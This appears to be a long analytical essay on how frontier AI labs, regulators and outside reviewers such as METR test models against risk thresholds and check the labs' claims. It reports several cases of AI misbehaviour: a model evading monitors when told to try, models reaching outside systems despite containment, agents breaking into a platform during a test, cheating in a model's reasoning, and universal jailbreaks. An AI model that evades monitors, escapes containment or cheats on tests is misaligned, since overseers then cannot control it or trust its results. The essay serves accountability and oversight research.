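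Patients usually want the device to work as much as their doctors do, and they can refuse treatment, complain or sue. A person whom a targeting system has wrongly marked as a fighter can do none of these things before the attack. Medical researchers can also stop a trial that is going badly. The Swedish team analysed safety after the first 80,033 women and could have returned everyone to two human readers if the software had been missing too many cancers. An army can also switch off its software, but it should not measure the error rate by attacking people.

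Frontier models are difficult even for medical regulators to assess. As of September 2026, none of the devices on the FDA's list used generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess such devices. According to the paper, MedTech Dive reports, there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The agency is considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A device would be given something like an exam and then used under supervision. The FDA also proposed letting the developers of the underlying models send it confidential information about them, so that it could review a device whose manufacturer had not built the model and did not know how it worked.

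An exam covers only a sample of what a doctor must know, and examiners assume that someone who answers those questions well will also do well on similar ones. That assumption may be less safe for a language model, which can answer a hard question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. A medical device is meant for particular patients, in a particular setting and for a particular purpose, which limits what tests have to cover. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the person asking it questions may be trying to make it fail.

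The FDA's paper also suggests accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for many medical products, because their errors are frequent enough to count and each one usually harms only one patient. If a device gives one patient in 500 a wrong result, the manufacturer can collect reports and correct the fault. Many of a frontier model's ordinary faults, such as bad medical or legal advice, are similar, so developers could monitor them in the same way.

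Safeguards against mass harm are harder to test because testers have no series of engineered epidemics to count. Even with about 175 interval cancers, the Swedish trial could not distinguish a 12% reduction from chance. Monitoring might catch someone's early attempts to get help from a model, but the first confirmed failure could be the attack itself. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, much faster than a manufacturer can fix a scanner in every hospital. But the developer cannot recall instructions that someone has already copied.

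## What do frontier labs test?

Unlike a medical device, a general-purpose model has no intended use for regulators to test it against, so the leading AI laboratories have started with a short list of outcomes they want to prevent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish their list in a policy called a frontier safety framework.

In such a policy, the developer names a feared outcome, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, and describes a *capability threshold*, the level at which a model could make that outcome much more likely. The developer runs evaluations to estimate how close a model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, or the developer can't show that it hasn't, the developer must add safeguards or stop. Google's list of principles promises "rigorous" testing without specifying what the tests are for, but its framework names the dangers and bases a decision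 on the result.

### From the first policies to Seoul

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, with safety levels loosely modelled on those biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its own policy that December, calling it a "living document". Google DeepMind (2024) followed in May 2024 with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

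Four days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, and the commitments included no penalties.

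The policies that companies later published vary a lot. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them. All 12 cover accountability and future updates, but only eight give conditions for halting development.

The three leading laboratories have also rewritten their safety frameworks. OpenAI originally promised not to release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 it replaced that ceiling, and it can now release a more dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped a promise to pause alone if necessary. It also separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry recommendations were Anthropic's own commitments in the previous version.

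### A threshold for novices

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help people with little expertise make biological weapons. The wording below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which appear to be the latest versions.

| | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
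|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not specified |
| **OpenAI** | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| **Google** | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Uplift" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

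Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover chemical weapons too, and Google's also covers radiological and nuclear ones.

The last column matters because a model's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 5 of 100 novices could write a workable plan with the tools of 2021, 15 could do so with rival chatbots already on the market, and 18 could with a new model. The new model more than triples the 2021 figure but adds only three people to the figure for rival chatbots. OpenAI's threshold uses the comparison with 2021, but OpenAI and Google may also consider rival models when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.

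### What stands in for an attack

Testing this threshold directly would mean letting novices try to make a weapon, so developers use substitutes. The cheapest to run are automated question sets. Specialists wrote OpenAI's, which cover five stages of creating a biological threat, including solving problems in the laboratory. For each automated test, OpenAI chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may be dangerous enough to need safeguards.

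OpenAI can follow these with what it calls deep dives. Experts may question the model at length, or outside scientists may run laboratory studies. Another method is an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

Each substitute can mislead in either direction. A model might answer every question correctly and still be of little use to someone who can't carry out the steps. Another might do badly in a test because it refuses to answer, yet help an attacker who gets around the refusals. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of its own policy that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several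 answers.

Google sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. If a model crosses one but Google judges that the danger is still distant, Google may move the threshold.

People inside each company make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decide. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it.

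### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, a stricter set that it had never used before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help novices with such weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had the ability.

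One piece of evidence was an uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had earlier estimated that a ratio of five or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

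So the result was on the acceptable side of Anthropic's own threshold, and the company adopted the safeguards anyway. That was cautious and probably right, because the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the internet-only group's score. If that group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of about 3.2. But the result did not determine the decision, and a less cautious company could have cited the same trial to justify releasing the model without the new safeguards.

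The safeguards included *classifiers*, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content in real time, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of the standard. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have had good reason for the change, since skilled insiders are much harder to stop than outsiders, but it relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

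In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It says it expects to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

### OpenAI reaches its highest level

OpenAI's framework also has a higher level, "Critical", for capabilities that would create a new kind of threat. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rule first applied in August 2026, to cyberattack capabilities rather than biological ones.

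On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and a longer one for its largest planned run. These pauses were also a response to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later.

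There was strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws. It scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Some of the answers may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving that test. In separate trials, experts watched it find new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

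It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, because the framework gives no figure for what counts as enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds should be lower because OpenAI has other layers of defence, including classifiers and limits on who can use the most advanced capabilities. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

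The framework affected OpenAI's actions. A test result led to a public designation, and the company delayed expensive work. The halt was partial, since smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have published a new version. It described the safeguards in blog posts and the system card instead.

### Where judgment remains

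These frameworks do better on the five-part test than any of the general lists of principles. In each assessment, the object is a particular model or group of models, the measured quantities are test scores, and the consequence is that the company adds safeguards or delays the model.

The failure threshold is the weakest part. OpenAI sets its indicative scores beforehand but does not give them in the framework, and its advisers can overrule them after reviewing all the evidence. Whether help is "meaningful" or safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is a matter of opinion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it weighs safety against innovation when deciding what risk is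 acceptable. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes one good.

The safeguards a company requires can also depend on what its competitors release. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise much and stays more protective than the competitor. Google may reason that its own release adds little danger if similar models are already available. This makes sense for one company deciding alone, but if several companies reason this way, they could all end up with weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen initially.

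Anthropic could report two shortfalls against its first policy because the requirements were specific. The policy required new evaluations every three months, and the company's own review found that one set had been three days late. The policy also called for evaluations to leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, and Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this. Shortfalls like the three-day delay could not be identified under a requirement to make a "strong argument". Anthropic then extended the interval to six months and noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict the margin reliably.

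Outsiders have a limited role. OpenAI brings in independent testers when they are available and it decides that a model needs them. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and leaves important information out of the public version. About once a year, it also commissions a check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the risks were acceptable. Google may involve outside experts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, welcomes the framework's new lower thresholds but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

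### What Europe's code adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most powerful models. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices match the code and California's law on frontier AI.

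The chapter follows the structure of the companies' frameworks. Signatories must identify risks, define levels of risk in terms of a model's measurable capabilities, test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The code requires them to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

| | The companies' frameworks | The EU code's safety chapter |
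|---|---|---|
| **Named object** | Models that the company thinks could reach a threshold | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act |
| **Measured quantity** | Scores on tests for risks the company selects | Scores on tests the company selects, for at least the four compulsory risks |
| **Failure threshold** | Set by the company | Set by the company, which must justify it to the EU's AI Office |
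| **Procedure run by someone with access** | Mostly the company's staff | The company's staff and, with exceptions, independent evaluators |
| **Consequence** | Safeguards, delay or a halt, as the company decides | The same, and the European Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer under the Act |

Europe has therefore added outside review and a penalty, but no numerical limit on risk. A signatory must report a model's risks to the AI Office before releasing the model in the EU, and must leave a safety margin for error in its tests. The signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable. Regulators could reject a weak justification for that decision, though they would have to show why it was weak without a fixed limit to cite.

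### Where the familiar principles went

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for fairness. OpenAI limits its framework to "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars, so a biased answer about a job application falls outside it. OpenAI studies bias separately, and Anthropic leaves risks short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on effects on society. The Astra system card includes tests of how the model treats teenagers and how often it refuses harmless requests, but the Preparedness Framework does not make release depend on them.

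For frontier labs, transparency mainly means a duty to publish findings about danger. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, discloses each redaction in it and gives the full version to at least 200 employees. OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for major releases. Google "aims" to inform governments if one of its models crosses a critical threshold and poses a serious unaddressed risk to the public. None of these commitments entitles a chatbot user to an explanation for a bad answer.

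Human oversight has changed more. In the civilian lists, a person checks the software's decisions about somebody else, whereas in the frontier frameworks people mostly watch the model itself. Google has a threshold for models that might evade basic supervision well enough to undermine human control.

OpenAI described an unusually concrete version of this duty in August. Automated monitors inspect the reasoning and actions of its most capable models in training and testing, and use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. For the most serious alerts, they page the company's safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could check this by planting alerts and timing the response. This default favours caution, whereas a reviewer who runs out of time in a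 targeting cell may be under pressure to let the strike go ahead.

### Who chose the risks?

Shoker and Dorsey, one of whom used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, object that the tests for whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. They argue that developers' promises not to build fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the software that already helps armies select targets. The most likely failures in that use, such as operators trusting the model too much or losing their own skills, do not show up when a developer tests the model by itself.

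OpenAI designs its safeguards against two dangers, a malicious user and a model that causes harm by itself. Neither category covers an army that buys a model legally, uses it as intended and relies on it too heavily.

The companies' best reply is that a narrow scope makes testing possible. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand to cover every obligation. A framework that tried to cover every harm might be as vague as the lists of principles.

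The threshold for novices is specific enough for scientists to design a trial around it, which nobody could do for "avoid harm". But requiring dangers to be measurable can exclude some of the worst ones. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objected that the framework applies only to specific, named things that might go wrong. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information.

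Measurability also doesn't explain every choice about what to test. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory, and the EU's code makes the subject compulsory. They differ even though the science of measuring manipulation is the same for all three.

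Military decision support would meet several of OpenAI's criteria. Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days of the war in Iran. Nobody has established how many involved AI, but a flawed system that helped choose targets throughout a long war could plausibly contribute to thousands of deaths, which cannot be remedied. The risk can also be measured, at least in part, by planting errors and running exercises that compare teams with and without the software. Whether the risk is new is debatable. Armies could bomb the wrong building long before 2021, which is the strongest reason to leave it out, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale.

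Europe's code does not fill the gap, since the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A lab could not fill it alone either, because it lacks the classified intelligence and trained crews that a realistic test needs. It could still test the model itself, for example by giving it old intelligence about a building that has since become a school and recording whether it requests newer images before recommending a strike.

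## What have outside reviews of frontier labs found?

Frontier labs set their own thresholds and mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. Outsiders have checked the labs by scoring their published documents, testing their models, and inspecting evidence inside the companies.

| Review | What the reviewer can see | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring documents** | Public policies and reports, and sometimes answers to a questionnaire | The company has promised or disclosed a lot |
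| **Testing a model** | The model, often before release and sometimes without its safeguards | These testers, in the time they had, did not get it to do certain dangerous things |
| **Inspecting internal evidence** | Unpublished results, private reports and staff, as far as the company allows | The company's public account matches its own records |

### Scoring what companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

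| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Every company did badly on "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers also criticised the top four companies for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

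The letter grades make small differences look larger. The index rounds down, so OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C for missing the higher grade by 0.02. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the seven reviewers agreed. Two of the indicators also raise doubts about the institute's neutrality. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if its tests were excellent.

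eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A safeguard can also fail in ways that nobody could detect by reading the company's documents. The July index praised Anthropic's content-screening classifiers as one of the industry's constructive efforts. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that in August the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

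In a 2025 paper, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looked more narrowly at the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate or specified a capability at which it would pause development.

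This review is demanding, but it scores only what a policy contains. A company could raise its score by adding a few well-chosen paragraphs and changing nothing else, and a company that follows a vague policy very carefully could still score badly.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues tried to score how well AI companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. Seven companies made eight promises in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. The promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The researchers wrote a rubric for each promise and looked for public evidence that the company had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

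The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the kind they were looking for. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reason not to.

OpenAI therefore scored 83% in one review and at most 35% in another in the same year. The scores differ because the first review tested 2023 promises that were fairly easy to keep, while SaferAI looked for things that no company had fully promised. Anyone quoting a safety score should also state the criteria used.

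### What government testers do

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023 under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test whether a model can help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and how well it does software and research tasks by itself. They also try to get around the model's safeguards.

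In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. The US institute gave it 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. o1 is long obsolete, but the report is a good example of what such tests can offer the public, because it names the model, identifies the set of tasks and gives a comparison. The report did not specify a score at which o1 would have failed.

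The British institute has since published more about trends than about particular models. In December 2025 it reported on its tests of more than 30 models. Its staff found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system they examined. But finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The institute did not name either model, so a buyer could not use the result to choose between them.

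Reporting how many hours it took to find a jailbreak is still much more useful than reporting a pass. If the testers had stopped after five hours, they would have found no jailbreak in the newer model and might have reported that its safeguards held, even though an attacker who spent a weekend on it could have found one.

CAISI published its most detailed results of 2025 on DeepSeek, a foreign developer whose models anyone can download. When testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The public learns about CAISI's findings on American models mainly from the companies that make them. OpenAI announced that year that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is a good outcome for a tester, although OpenAI decided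 how to describe it.

The private nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR could not see how OpenAI had trained the model, so its conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's word.

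A model's scores also don't measure whether the environment it runs in is secure. During security tests in 2026, models from several laboratories reached real outside systems despite a claim that they were contained.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Testing finished models would be a slow way to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, since the evidence is in a company's unreleased models, computing records and staff. METR has been getting closer to that evidence. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR noted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, with stated exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities.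 According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that the report used a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions as evidence of the overall risk.

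The August report kept that risk at "low". Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

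In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration of R&D. METR could make this judgment only because it had also seen the private report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

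METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing records, headcount and figures on how staff used AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

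Outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
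| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

To explain the last row, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's older results, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure. A model can improve quickly at tasks with clear answers without improving as much at messier work.

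METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It did not find that AI was improving itself without people. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life".

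*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up software progress to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If each had been contributing one unit a year and compute's contribution stayed the same, software would have to contribute three units for the total to rise from two to four. If software had been contributing two units to compute's one, it would have to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

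Better software in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated about 12. The two estimates are close, but this is not very strong evidence, because the model is simple and METR had warned in May that it is hard to get calibrated answers from this kind of survey.

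### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this was because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That concern is reasonable, since methods for speeding up research could be very valuable to a rival and could make the acceleration worse. But the public has to take METR's word for the central conclusion, and METR acknowledges that this is not ideal.

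METR did publish a table of the material it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. It could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

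Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had promised narrower redactions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave up any veto over METR's publications and limited redactions to preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The assessment had begun two months before the announcement, which may explain why the company could remove so much more. The next assessment should show whether the new categories are narrow in practice.

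### Can a company meet a threshold by expecting to?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, the threshold is met if the company observes *or expects* overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

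In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report on 6 November and thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

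Counting an expected doubling of progress makes sense as a precaution. The confidence interval for Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a year of data could not settle whether progress had doubled, and a company that waited for proof might act a year late. Because an observed doubling also counts, including expectations can only make the company respond sooner.

But it is very hard to show that a company has broken such a rule. If Anthropic had declared nothing in November, a critic would have had to prove what its managers privately expected. In August, the company thought it plausible that progress had already doubled, but told the public that it hadn't. That doesn't settle whether it "expected" a doubling by the autumn, because the policy, as Cotra describes it, doesn't specify how likely an outcome must be to count as expected.

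Even the observed half of the rule needs more detail about what the data must rule out and which baseline to use. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI-supported screening would fail unless the data ruled out a set amount of harm. Under that principle, Anthropic would already have met the threshold, because the data do not rule out a doubling. It would be well short on the same figures if the data had to rule out anything less than a doubling. METR also warns that the earlier period, used as the baseline, may have been unusually slow, in which case its ratio is too high.

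An expectation can be tested if someone writes it down in advance. Every three months, Anthropic could file with METR its estimate of the probability that its index will grow at least twice as fast as a fixed baseline over the following six months. It could also commit to treating 50% as an expectation. An auditor could then check whether the forecast existed, what it was and whether the company acted on it.

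Nobody can refute a single forecast of 20%, because unlikely things happen, but an auditor can test a long series. If a company made 20 independent forecasts of 20%, all honest and well judged, the chance of ten or more of the events happening would be about 0.3%. Collecting 20 forecasts about one threshold would take a long time, and forecasts about the same models are not independent, so the auditor would need the company to predict smaller things too, such as benchmark scores or the share of experiments that AI runs.

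The declaration should have at least one consequence that outsiders can look for. If the public version of a risk report on such a model omits important information, the report must undergo outside review. After November's redactions, it seems very likely that any public version will omit important information.

### Who pays, who asks and who can delay a release

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who picks the questions | Power over a release |
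|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Its donors | The institute, with weights chosen by its reviewers | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The institute, within the access a developer grants | None of its own |
| CAISI | The US government | CAISI, within the access a developer grants | None of its own, but its parent department has used other powers |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with free use of Anthropic's models | METR, although Anthropic dropped one check | None |

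None of these reviewers charges the laboratory, which is better than the usual arrangement in New York, where employers pay for their own bias audits. METR is also well funded, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

METR depends on the companies for access, and it admits that it could lose some by criticising redactions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. During the assessment, Anthropic offered a job to one team member, who declined it. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

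METR's record is better than this suggests. It said publicly that the February report did not support its conclusion and that the August report understated the acceleration, and neither criticism can have been welcome. Its main finding in November is a weaker test of its independence. Anthropic's chief executive had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, and news that its products are improving twice as fast is unlikely to hurt a company preparing to sell shares.

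A better test would have been METR's planned examination of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic withdrew this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the withdrawal does not show that the answer was embarrassing. But a reviewer does not fully control a review if the company can remove a question partway through. Publishing the list of questions before the work starts would at least let readers see which ones were dropped.

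Anthropic now gives six METR employees laptops, desks and access to internal tools, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank, however, cannot remove its examiners, and their agency can order it to change what it does. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

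The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after its public release. The department used export-control law and cited national security, so it did not need to show that the model had failed a particular test. An evaluator such as METR can find a specific fault before a release but has no power to stop it. A laboratory's contract with its evaluators could let them delay a release for 14 days by objecting in writing, while the board read the objection and published a reply.

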